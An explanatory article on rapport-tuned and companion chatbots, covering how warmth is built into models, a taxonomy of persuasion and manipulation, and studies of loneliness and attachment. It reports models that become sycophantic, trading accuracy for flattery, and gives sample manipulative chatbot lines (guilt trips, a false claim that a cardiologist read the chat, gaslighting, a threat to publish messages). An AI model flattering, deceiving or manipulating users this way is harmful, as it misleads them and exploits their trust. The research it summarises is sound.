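# Rapport-Building AI: Companionship, Persuasion and Manipulation

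## What rapport-tuned chatbots are and how they are made

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. Rapport tuning means training, steering or instructing such a model so that users feel liked, understood and connected to it. People use companion chatbots, such as Replika and the characters on Character.ai, as friends, partners or confidants. General assistants are also tuned for rapport to some extent. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, point out that OpenAI trains its models to be "empathetic" and "engaging", and that Anthropic wants its models to keep a "warm relationship" with users.

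Suppose someone tells a chatbot about a bad week and gets this reply: "I'm really glad you told me. You've been carrying this on your own for a long time, and anyone would be worn out. I'm here tonight if you want to talk it through." The same message could come from a well-designed companion meant to help a lonely person through the night, an app whose owners earn more the longer people stay, or a criminal who plans to propose a fraudulent investment three weeks later. In all three cases, the reader would probably feel better.

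Rapport is dual-use, meaning that it can serve helpful or harmful ends. A filter can't detect the harmful use from the message itself, because the difference lies in how the conversation continues and who gains from it. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by Google researchers, treats "trust and rapport" as one of six mechanisms by which AI systems persuade. Systems build rapport through politeness, praise, agreement, mirroring of the user's mood, apparent shared interests, and remarks that express empathy or refer to the relationship itself. El-Sayed and colleagues observe that people listen more readily to a good argument from someone they trust, and that the same trust leaves them open to manipulation.

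### How many people use chatbots for company

In spring 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Over the previous year, 33% had used AI for company, conversation or emotional support; 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Younger people did so more, and heavy users of AI were 11 times as likely as others to have done so.

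Only 5% had used a product made for companionship, while 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT. Just a third of the sample had sought company from AI, so the 68% is presumably a share of that third. Most people who want company from a chatbot therefore get it from one that isn't sold as a companion.

The sample matched the census on age, gender and race, but it came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. These people may use chatbots more than others do, so the survey may overstate use. Growth in AI use since 2025 would have raised the true figure. Kirk and colleagues also cite reports that put companionship use among American teenagers as high as 70%. The gap is probably due partly to age and partly to what each survey counts as companionship.

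### How developers build rapport into a model

Developers first train a model on a huge body of text, then adjust its behaviour in post-training. The part of this stage that shapes the model's manner is called character or persona training. Companies publish little about how they do it, so the clearest descriptions come from academic experiments.

The most direct method is to train the model on examples of warm replies. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) describe the full procedure in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the preprint of their 2026 article. They started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. After filtering out explicit material, they sorted the rest by type of request and sampled evenly across the types, which gave them 1,617 conversations containing 3,667 replies. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite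 each reply in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend. They told it to offer reassurance, validate feelings, and use contractions and the word "we", but not to use emojis or change any facts.

Ibrahim and colleagues then trained five models on the rewritten replies. This step, supervised fine-tuning, alters a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, so that the warm reply becomes more probable. Four of the models were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run or change them. For those the team used low-rank adaptation, which freezes each original weight matrix *W* and learns a small correction to it:

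*W′* = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

*B* and *A* are narrow matrices that share a dimension *r*, here 8, so training adjusts few values compared with the number in the full model. Training took two H100 processors, or three for the largest of the four models. The fifth model, GPT-4o, is closed, so the team trained it through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service.

Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as the degree to which a model's output leads users to infer good intentions, through signs of trustworthiness, friendliness and sociability. To measure it they used an older model, GPT-2, to calculate how much more probable a reply is after words like "My friend said" than after words like "The stranger said". The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

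log P(reply | friend) − log P(reply | stranger)

Warmth scores rose steeply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, and human raters agreed that the new replies were warmer. The training also made the models less accurate. The source conversations were everyday requests for facts, code, stories and advice, so a developer does not need to collect intimate messages to make a chatbot sound intimate.

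A chatbot can also become warm without its developers intending it. In preference training, people compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they like better. Developers typically train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the chatbot until its replies score well. Through this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot learns whatever qualities the raters like. If they reward agreement, it becomes sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Large developers have an advantage with this method because they can collect ratings from many users.

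Kirk and colleagues argue that the timing of the ratings matters too. Raters judge short, separate exchanges, while users may talk to the chatbot every day for months, so raters can favour a trait that appeals in the first five minutes even if users later tire of it. They also collected answers to 100 test prompts from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers for relationship-seeking, meaning behaviour that invites a bond, such as simulated emotion, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. The average score rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. Preference training would explain the rise, but so would deliberate persona training, and the trend alone is not enough to distinguish them.

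Instructing a model takes much less work than training it. A chatbot's operator can write a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. It can set a tone, or create a persona with a name, a job and a past. Ibrahim and colleagues gave two unmodified models a system prompt of about a page, with much the same requests for empathy and closeness that GPT-4o had received, and saw similar but weaker and less consistent effects on accuracy. Anyone who can write a paragraph can give a model such instructions, and a user can do so by picking a "friendly" setting from a menu.

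A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so other software has to supply its memory. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, GPT-4o summarised each day's chat, noting facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, the advice the chatbot had given and anything it had claimed about itself. Weekly summaries then condensed the daily ones. The software added these summaries to the system prompt before the next session, so the chatbot could ask, for example, how a job interview had gone. This doesn't change the model's weights, so any operator can add memory to any model.

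The newest method changes a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text at each layer of the model. A steering vector is a direction in the space of activations that corresponds to some trait. Kirk and colleagues built one for relationship-seeking, *v*, and added it at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, so that the activations *h* became *h* + λ*v*. The model was most sociable when the multiplier λ was +1, cold and formal at −1, and unchanged from Meta's release at 0. The median model of 2025 would sit at about 0.28 on this scale.

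To find *v*, they assembled 15,896 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. Write *g*(*r*) for the amount by which adding *dv* to the activations raises the log-probability of a reply *r*, where *d* is +1 or −1 at random. Training then looks for the *v* that minimises the average of

−log σ( *d*β [ *g*(seeking reply) − *g*(avoiding reply) ] )

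Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set at 0.1, controls how far the steered model can move from the original. When *d* is +1, the formula favours a vector that makes the seeking reply more probable relative to the avoiding one. When *d* is −1, it favours the reverse, so a single vector can both add and remove the trait.

Steering gave finer control than prompting. One unit of λ raised the relationship-seeking score by 2.39 points out of ten, while an equivalent change in a written persona raised it by 1.83 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 for GPT-4o. Steering was also harder to undo. When simulated users asked the chatbot halfway through to change its manner, prompted models' scores shifted by around four points, while the steered model's shifted by less than a quarter of a point. This stability let Kirk and colleagues run a month-long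 trial in which people grew more attached to relationship-seeking models without any measurable gain in well-being. In a product, it might mean that asking a chatbot to stop acting like a girlfriend doesn't work.

Steering requires access to a model's activations, so only the model's developer and people working with open weights can use it. Many people work with open weights, and they can use every other method too. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse and shut accounts, but nobody can do that for a model running on someone's own hardware. Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion apps to keep using accessible fine-tuning much like theirs, and they warn that bad actors could use the resulting models against vulnerable people.

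### Persuasion, manipulation and gaslighting

El-Sayed and colleagues divide influence into persuasion, coercion and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). Persuasion includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. This definition falls between those of philosophers who reserve the word "persuasion" for appeals to reason and those who stretch it to include threats. The table applies the scheme to chatbot outputs that are all meant to get a user with chest pain to see a doctor.

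| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence on a belief or action that the person could resist | Any of the next four rows |
| Rational persuasion | Persuasion through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence | Explaining which symptoms call for an examination |
| Manipulation | Persuasion that exploits biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to weaken the person's decision-making | "If you cared about me at all, you'd go" |
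| Deception | Manipulation that instils a false belief | Claiming that a cardiologist has read the chat |
| Gaslighting | Manipulation that makes people distrust their own memory, perception or judgement | "You never notice when you're ill. Let me decide" |
| Coercion | Threats or incentives too strong to resist | Threatening to publish the user's messages |

Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client about their body.

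Gaslighting takes its name from *Gas Light*, a 1938 play in which a husband tries to convince his wife that she cannot trust what she sees of the gas lights in their home (Kirk-Giannini, *Dilemmatic Gaslighting*). *Epistemic dimensions of gaslighting* (Spear, 2019) describes it as an attempt to gain control over someone by undermining her view of herself as an independent judge. Correcting someone's arithmetic is not gaslighting, because it does not question their general competence. The dictionary definition that Kirk-Giannini quotes lists dependency on the perpetrator as a usual result. This makes gaslighting a particular worry with companion chatbots, since a person who no longer trusts their own judgement needs someone else's, and the chatbot is always available.

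Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and whether warmth counts depends on the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) opens with ten tactics that one could reasonably call manipulative, and the first is charming someone into wanting to please you. According to one influential theory, manipulation is hidden influence. Someone who picks a warm companion knowing how its makers produced the warmth is hardly under hidden influence. According to other theories, manipulation is trickery that leads a person into a false belief or an emotion that does not fit the situation. Feeling guilty for leaving a program that says it will be lonely would fit that description. Still other theories define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, such as nagging or threatening to withdraw affection.

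Each theory has trouble with some cases. Guilt trips and nagging are manipulative but not hidden, and a charm offensive can be manipulative without tricking anyone. Some non-rational influence is also not manipulative. Dressing up for a job interview tells the employer very little about the applicant, but people accept it. A friendly tone seems closer to dressing up for an interview than to a guilt trip. It becomes a problem when it implies claims about the chatbot. El-Sayed and colleagues hold that AI systems cannot have emotions or bonds, so any behaviour that suggests them risks deceiving the user. Some people would dispute that premise, but a chatbot's story about its childhood is false whether or not AI systems can have emotions.

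A further question is whether something without intentions can manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tests many versions of an interface and keeps those that hold people's attention. It might end up using tricks that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. One answer is that manipulation does not require intention. Another is that the designers are at fault for taking too little care to prevent such results. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question by defining manipulative *outputs* by their likely effect on the user's decision-making. That approach seems more practical for preference training, since a model may learn to flatter users without anyone having planned it.

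### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Manipulation can wrong a person even when it does them good. If the guilt trip in the table sends a user to hospital in time to treat a heart attack, the user is better off, but the chatbot still used guilt when it could have given reasons. El-Sayed and colleagues call this a process harm, a harm to the person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. An outcome harm follows from what the person comes to believe or do.

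Honest persuasion can also lead to harm. An honest argument may persuade someone to cook a nutritious meal for a child when neither party knows the child is allergic to an ingredient. Advice to count calories may help one person and endanger another who is already underweight. Because outcomes depend so much on circumstances, El-Sayed and colleagues prefer to aim safeguards at the process. They rate deception and openly manipulative strategies such as gaslighting as having the highest risk of process harm, and personalisation as having the lowest, since fitting an honest argument to its listener does not in itself harm them. They place trust and rapport in between, but concede that the ordering "is not an exact science".

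Not everyone agrees that manipulation is always wrong. According to the encyclopedia, Shlomo Cohen counts the small kindnesses that smooth over social awkwardness as manipulation and thinks they are mostly harmless. But this is largely a dispute about how broadly to use the word. Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong only when it leaves its target worse off. If that view is mistaken, improving users' mood is not enough to make a companion chatbot's methods acceptable.

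### Capability, propensity and use

Capability is what a model can do when asked, propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way, and use is the purpose to which people put it. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested a Google model under two conditions that help separate capability from propensity. In one, they told the model to use particular manipulative cues in its messages, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, they gave it a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and counted the cues that appeared anyway. They separately measured efficacy, the change in what people believed or did afterwards, and found that the frequency of cues did not reliably predict it.

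Rapport tuning mainly changes a model's propensity rather than its capability. An unmodified model will give warm replies when given a page of instructions, so it must already have the capability, and nearly any current model could write the late-night message to the tired user. This is a problem for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which some AI companies add safeguards, because ordinary helpful models have the same skill that would trigger them. A propensity test would detect a companion that guilt-trips people unprompted, but a well-mannered model would pass if it were tested before a scammer gave it instructions. Evidence of how a model is being used is mostly in the system prompt and the later conversation. The provider of a closed model can look at both, but when an open-weight model runs on private hardware, the person running the scam may be the only one who can.

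## Companions that relieve loneliness and distress

Several experiments show that a warm chatbot can make a lonely person feel less lonely, at least for a while. A clinical trial also found that a chatbot designed for therapy eased depression and anxiety. Researchers know much less about how months of companionship affect people, and some recent studies suggest that time with chatbots replaces time with people.

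### Short-term relief

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues tested their own chatbot, Jessie, which they had instructed to be upbeat and talkative. They assigned people recruited online to spend 15 minutes talking to Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. A fifth group talked to Jessie but believed they were talking to a person. Everyone rated statements such as "I feel left out" beforehand and afterwards, which gave a loneliness score out of 100.

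| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to Jessie | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talking to Jessie, believing it human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talking to another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Talking to Jessie lowered loneliness by about seven points, about as much as talking to a person did. Both effects were around a quarter of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call small. The drop after YouTube was so slight that it could be due to chance. The groups were small, partly because De Freitas and colleagues excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing comprehension checks. Most of those excluded had missed one confusing question, and the results held when those people were included.

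The human partner in this experiment was a stranger doing a paid task, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a friend. Participants had expected Jessie to help less than it did. Some lonely people may never try a companion because they assume it won't work.

A later experiment with 1,381 people came closer to isolating the effect of rapport. Each person talked for 15 minutes to GPT-4, which was instructed to act as a caring companion, a formal assistant that helped with any topic but offered no emotional response, or a tool that only did arithmetic, unit conversion and grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 points with the assistant, and did not change significantly with the tool. Since all three used the same model, most of the benefit must have come from the companion's manner. However, the assistant was colder than ordinary ChatGPT, so a typical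 assistant might have done better.

De Freitas and colleagues think the companion worked mainly by making people feel heard, meaning they felt it received what they said with attention, empathy and respect. Participants rated the companion 71 out of 100 on making them feel heard, and the assistant 25. In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the companion's advantage over the assistant as its conversational skill did. These results fit the explanation, but the experiment did not vary feeling heard separately from the companion's other features. Participants also gave these ratings after the chat, so those whose mood had already improved may have rated the chatbot more generously.

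De Freitas and colleagues ran a final experiment with 713 people and asked about loneliness only at the end, because people who answer the same loneliness questions before and after talking to a friendly chatbot can guess what the researchers hope to see. The companion group scored 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for people who had talked to the arithmetic-and-grammar chatbot. Participants could still have guessed the purpose from the questions at the end, but the effect did not depend on asking twice.

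### Whether the relief lasts

De Freitas and colleagues also followed people for a week. One group talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only filled in a daily loneliness survey. Among those who talked to Jessie, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it, and the drop was about as large on the last day as on the second.

But loneliness also declined over the week in the control group, perhaps because even a daily survey feels like a caring check-in. The chatbot group reported less loneliness after its conversations than the control group did, but this gap did not grow from day to day. Each conversation seems to have relieved loneliness anew without making people steadily less lonely.

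A trial with a different comparison was less encouraging. In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to text a randomly chosen fellow student, talk to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or write a brief journal entry every day for two weeks. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), only the students who texted a peer were less lonely afterwards, and talking to Sam helped no more than journaling.

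This is compatible with the earlier experiments because De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured how people felt as they left a conversation, while Li and colleagues measured whether two weeks of conversations had changed how lonely people were. Li told 404 Media that people feel better straight after talking to AI. Her co-author Folk compared chatbots to "social junk food", pleasant at the time but less nourishing than human company. The human partners in the earlier experiments were also paid strangers who chatted for only 15 minutes, whereas new students who text each other for two weeks may become friends.

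Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games, and also found that the chatbot had no overall effect on their social health after three weeks. Kirk and colleagues likewise found no gain in well-being after a month with a relationship-seeking model. It seems that companions reliably make people feel less lonely for an hour or so, but that nobody has shown they do so for longer.

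### A chatbot designed as treatment

The best evidence of a longer benefit comes from Therabot, a generative chatbot developed at Dartmouth College to treat mental illness rather than provide companionship. In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms. Each had major depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave some of them Therabot and daily prompts to use it, and put the rest on a waiting list.

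Depressive symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users, anxiety symptoms by 31% and concerns related to eating disorders by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These percentages compare users with their own earlier scores. Some of the improvement would have happened anyway, because depression often eases with time and people tend to join trials when they feel especially bad. Therabot users also improved more than people on a waiting list, a comparison that accounts for these effects.

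A waiting list is a weak comparison, though, because people on it know they are getting nothing, while people given a new treatment expect to improve. The trial therefore shows that Therabot is better than waiting, but not that it is better than a human therapist, a self-help book or a friendly chatbot with no clinical training. But for many patients, waiting is the realistic alternative. Nicholas Jacobson, a senior researcher on the trial, estimates in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety.

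Therabot and companion apps may send similar messages, but their makers built them for different purposes. The Dartmouth team wrote Therabot's training material from current evidence on psychotherapy, particularly cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. They then tested it on people with particular conditions and measured their symptoms. Heinz and colleagues say in Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) that companion apps are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms". A treatment aims to reach the point where the patient no longer needs it, which is when a subscription business would lose a customer.

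Rapport probably contributed to Therabot's results. Heinz and colleagues wanted to combine specific techniques with the "nonspecific factors" that help psychotherapy succeed, such as the bond between therapist and patient. But every Therabot user got both, so the trial cannot show how much the bond contributed. The 51% figure is therefore not evidence for companion apps, which offer the bond without the treatment. The Dartmouth researchers also warn that generative AI can endanger people in a mental health crisis if no clinician oversees it.

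### The Replika survey

Before these trials, defenders of companion apps often cited a survey of students who used Replika. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students in late 2021, all of whom had used the app for more than a month. Thirty, or 3%, volunteered that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. About half described it as a friend or companion, 18% described something like therapy, and 37% reported no benefit.

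Those thirty accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but they can't show how many lives the app saved. Suicidal crises often pass, and without a similar group of students who did not use Replika, nobody can know what would have happened to these thirty otherwise. Maples and colleagues also recruited from a list of the app's users and required a month of use. Anyone who found it upsetting would probably have quit before then, and the survey could not reach anyone who had died. The survey also found that 90% of respondents were lonely, but it can't establish whether Replika attracted lonely students or made students lonelier.

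The survey also covers a version of Replika that no longer exists. In 2021, Replika combined an early language model with scripted conversations, some written by clinical psychologists, and referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. Today's companions are far more fluent, and not all of their makers take such precautions.

### Heavy use and loneliness

The main evidence on the other side came from two linked studies by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In one, a trial reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 981 finished. Each participant got one of nine combinations of version and task. The versions were text, a voice with a professional manner, and a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice.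 The tasks were to discuss a set personal topic, a set impersonal topic, or anything the participant chose.

At the end of the month, participants were slightly less lonely on average, but they also socialised less with other people. Every group used ChatGPT, so there is no way to tell whether it caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes.

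The most discussed finding was that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. They also reported more problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with other parts of life. The average participant used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user for about 28, so even the heaviest use was light compared with an evening spent talking to an AI companion.

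In the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed 4,076 users. The classifiers flagged signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Even among about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, most rarely or never triggered the classifiers, but a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across all users could therefore hide serious problems among a few.

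None of this shows that heavy use makes people lonely. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person a version of ChatGPT and a task, but participants decided how long to talk. If a participant's flatmate moved out in the second week, that person might become lonelier, see fewer people and talk to ChatGPT more. The data would then look the same as if ChatGPT had caused the loneliness. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for changes in their lives during the month.

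The randomised comparisons are better evidence about rapport, and they do not suggest that a warm manner is harmful in itself. At equal amounts of use, people who used either the engaging or the professional voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Among heavy users, the professional voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text was. But the engaging voice kept people talking longest, at 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the professional voice and 4.4 for text. If a warm voice does harm by holding people's attention, a comparison at equal amounts of use would not show it.

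*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year to test whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or the reverse. People who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more emotional isolation on a single survey question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict any change in connection. Loneliness probably leads people to chatbots, but the evidence that chatbots make them lonelier is suggestive at best. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory.

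### Older people who live alone

Older people living alone may have more to gain from AI companions than the students and online survey-takers who are easier to study, but the trials so far are too small to settle whether they do. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools eight trials of chatbots and robots with 611 people, but only three of them, with 190 people in total, measured loneliness. Loneliness fell by an estimated 0.67 standard deviations in those three trials, which would be a substantial benefit. However, the 95% confidence interval ran from a reduction of 2.57 to an increase of 1.23, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large reduction in loneliness to a large increase.

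Studies of smart speakers are more hopeful but harder to interpret. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which frequent users of an AI speaker were less lonely two months later. But people who are already recovering from loneliness may be more inclined to use a new device. *The groundbreaking new research revealing what drives loneliness* (Bennett, 2026) reports on a study of 34 people over 50 who lived alone and used an Amazon Echo for at least half an hour a day. Their loneliness fell slightly over three months, and it fell more among those whose Echo had a screen for video calls. One man in his sixties used his to call a niece he had not seen in a long time. The device may have helped him mainly by putting him in touch with her.

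### Replacing people or helping to reach them

Researchers have two competing hypotheses about how AI companions affect human relationships. The displacement hypothesis is that people who give time and attention to a chatbot have less left for other people. The stimulation hypothesis is that a chatbot gives people practice, confidence or encouragement that they carry into their other relationships. Each could be true of some people.

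The evidence that companions stimulate human relationships comes mostly from users' own accounts. In the survey by Maples and colleagues, 23% of the students outside the group of thirty said Replika had stimulated their human relationships, 8% said it had displaced them, and the other 69% reported neither. But users may not notice displacement, because it consists of things that never happened, such as a call they did not make.

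Researchers can measure displacement directly by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and enforced the ban with software that blocked more than thirty assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.1 standard deviations, and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after the ban ended among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI.

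This is the best causal evidence for displacement, though the effect is small. Participants knew they were giving up AI, so they may have expected to feel better or made a point of going out more. In written answers, 42% of the two-week group reported little or no change in their social lives. Zhao and colleagues also found no significant effect on mood or general well-being. Because 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, the experiment mostly tested the effect of losing an assistant rather than a companion. Someone who gives up a companion might gain more human contact, because the companion had been substituting for it, or might be left with nobody to talk to.

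The evidence on companion users is still observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the follow-up, those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more spent less time with people in person, and those with less in-person contact reported lower well-being. These measures all come from the follow-up survey, so they cannot show whether people withdrew because of the chatbot or turned to it after losing touch with others.

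Whether a companion replaces time with other people depends on what its user would otherwise be doing. A first-year student who talks to a companion instead of classmates gives up good chances to make friends, while a housebound widower awake at three in the morning may give up nothing. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower well-being, which complicates the case for offering companions to the most isolated people. That finding is also a correlation, and people with few friends and a pressing need for support were probably worse off to begin with.

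Developers could also train companions to encourage users to spend time with other people. In the MIT trial, ChatGPT already reminded users of the value of human connection in an average of 23% of its text replies. Even so, the heaviest users were socialising less at the end of the month than at the start.

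## A month-long trial of relationship-seeking AI

Most experiments on companion chatbots compare talking to a chatbot with doing something else, such as texting a stranger or keeping a journal. In spring 2025, Kirk and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, instead tested how people respond over several weeks when the same chatbot does more, or less, to befriend them. People who talked to a relationship-seeking model enjoyed it less as the weeks went by, but became sadder about parting from it.

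### Setting the dose

The steering vector's multiplier λ controlled how Llama-3.1-70B treated the user, from cold at −1 to relationship-seeking at +1. At +1, the model joked, described feelings and experiences of its own, and expressed personal interest in the user. In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at various values of λ. Their ratings of how relationship-seeking the model was rose linearly with λ, while the replies stayed coherent. The model did worse on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning at −1.5 and +1.5, so the trial used only −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1.

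Of the 2,028 UK adults who signed up, 1,996 had at least one conversation. Kirk and colleagues gave each person one of the five doses at random and asked them to talk to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half the participants discussed emotional and personal matters, such as health, careers and relationships. The other half debated UK policy with a chatbot that argued in favour of each proposal. Half of all participants had a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations. Everyone earned £12 an hour, and 91% of those who started stayed to the end.

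A separate group of 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered more questions about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned doses within each study, but did not randomly assign people to the studies. Differences between the two studies' results could therefore come from differences between the people in them.

For most outcomes, the main comparison is between the two relationship-seeking versions (+0.5 and +1) and the two cold versions (−0.5 and −1). An ordinary assistant falls somewhere in between, so replacing it with a relationship-seeking one would probably have smaller effects than the trial's main figures suggest.

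### How people responded over the month

The table shows how much higher people scored with the relationship-seeking versions than with the cold ones. All scales run from 0 to 100, and where participants answered repeatedly, the figures are averages over the month.

| What participants rated | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
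| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |
| How conscious AI seems | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious or has feelings | +4.9 |

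After the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only four points. It shrank because ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell while ratings of the cold ones rose. Boredom with the study can't explain this, since it would have lowered both. People may have grown used to whichever manner they got.

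Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by about two points a week across the trial, and faster at higher doses. Most of the rise came in the final week, when the conversations were ending for good rather than stopping for a weekend, so the upward trend is weaker evidence of deepening attachment than the gap between the relationship-seeking and cold versions. Over the same four weeks, people felt less and less connected and understood, and this decline was also steeper at higher doses.

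Kirk and colleagues wanted a measure of attachment that didn't rely on self-report. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them the chance to say goodbye to the chatbot. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, yet 44% of participants did so. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session study, though some of these people may just have been polite. Goodbyes were most common at a dose of +0.5 but also fairly common at −1, so the relationship-seeking and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. At −1, about 16% of those who said goodbye felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other doses.

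Engagement, attachment, friendship and interest in future companionship all peaked at a dose of +0.5 and were lower at +1, the highest dose. Kirk and colleagues liken this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. They tested only five doses, so the true peak could lie somewhat to either side of +0.5. If the pattern holds in commercial products, a company that wanted to maximise attachment would build a moderately friendly chatbot rather than a gushing one, and a regulator looking for extravagant declarations of love might miss it.

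The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed emotional topics scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, about three times the effect of relationship-seeking. The gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. This suggests people can come to rely on a fairly neutral assistant if they confide in it every day.

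Memory had surprisingly little effect, although participants clearly noticed whether the chatbot remembered them. A relationship-seeking manner may also have given some impression of memory. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher on remembering earlier conversations.

### Changed beliefs about AI

The largest effect in the table is the shift toward seeing the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. This shift had appeared by the end of the first week, though participants on average still saw their chatbot as closer to a tool.

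Beliefs about consciousness took longer to change. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether AI assistants seemed conscious and, separately, whether they really were. They also asked whether AI could feel emotions, or pain when insulted. A month with a relationship-seeking version raised belief that AI really has such experiences by about five points, while a single session had no significant effect. Unlike attachment, this belief kept increasing up to the highest dose. Most participants still thought AI was not conscious.

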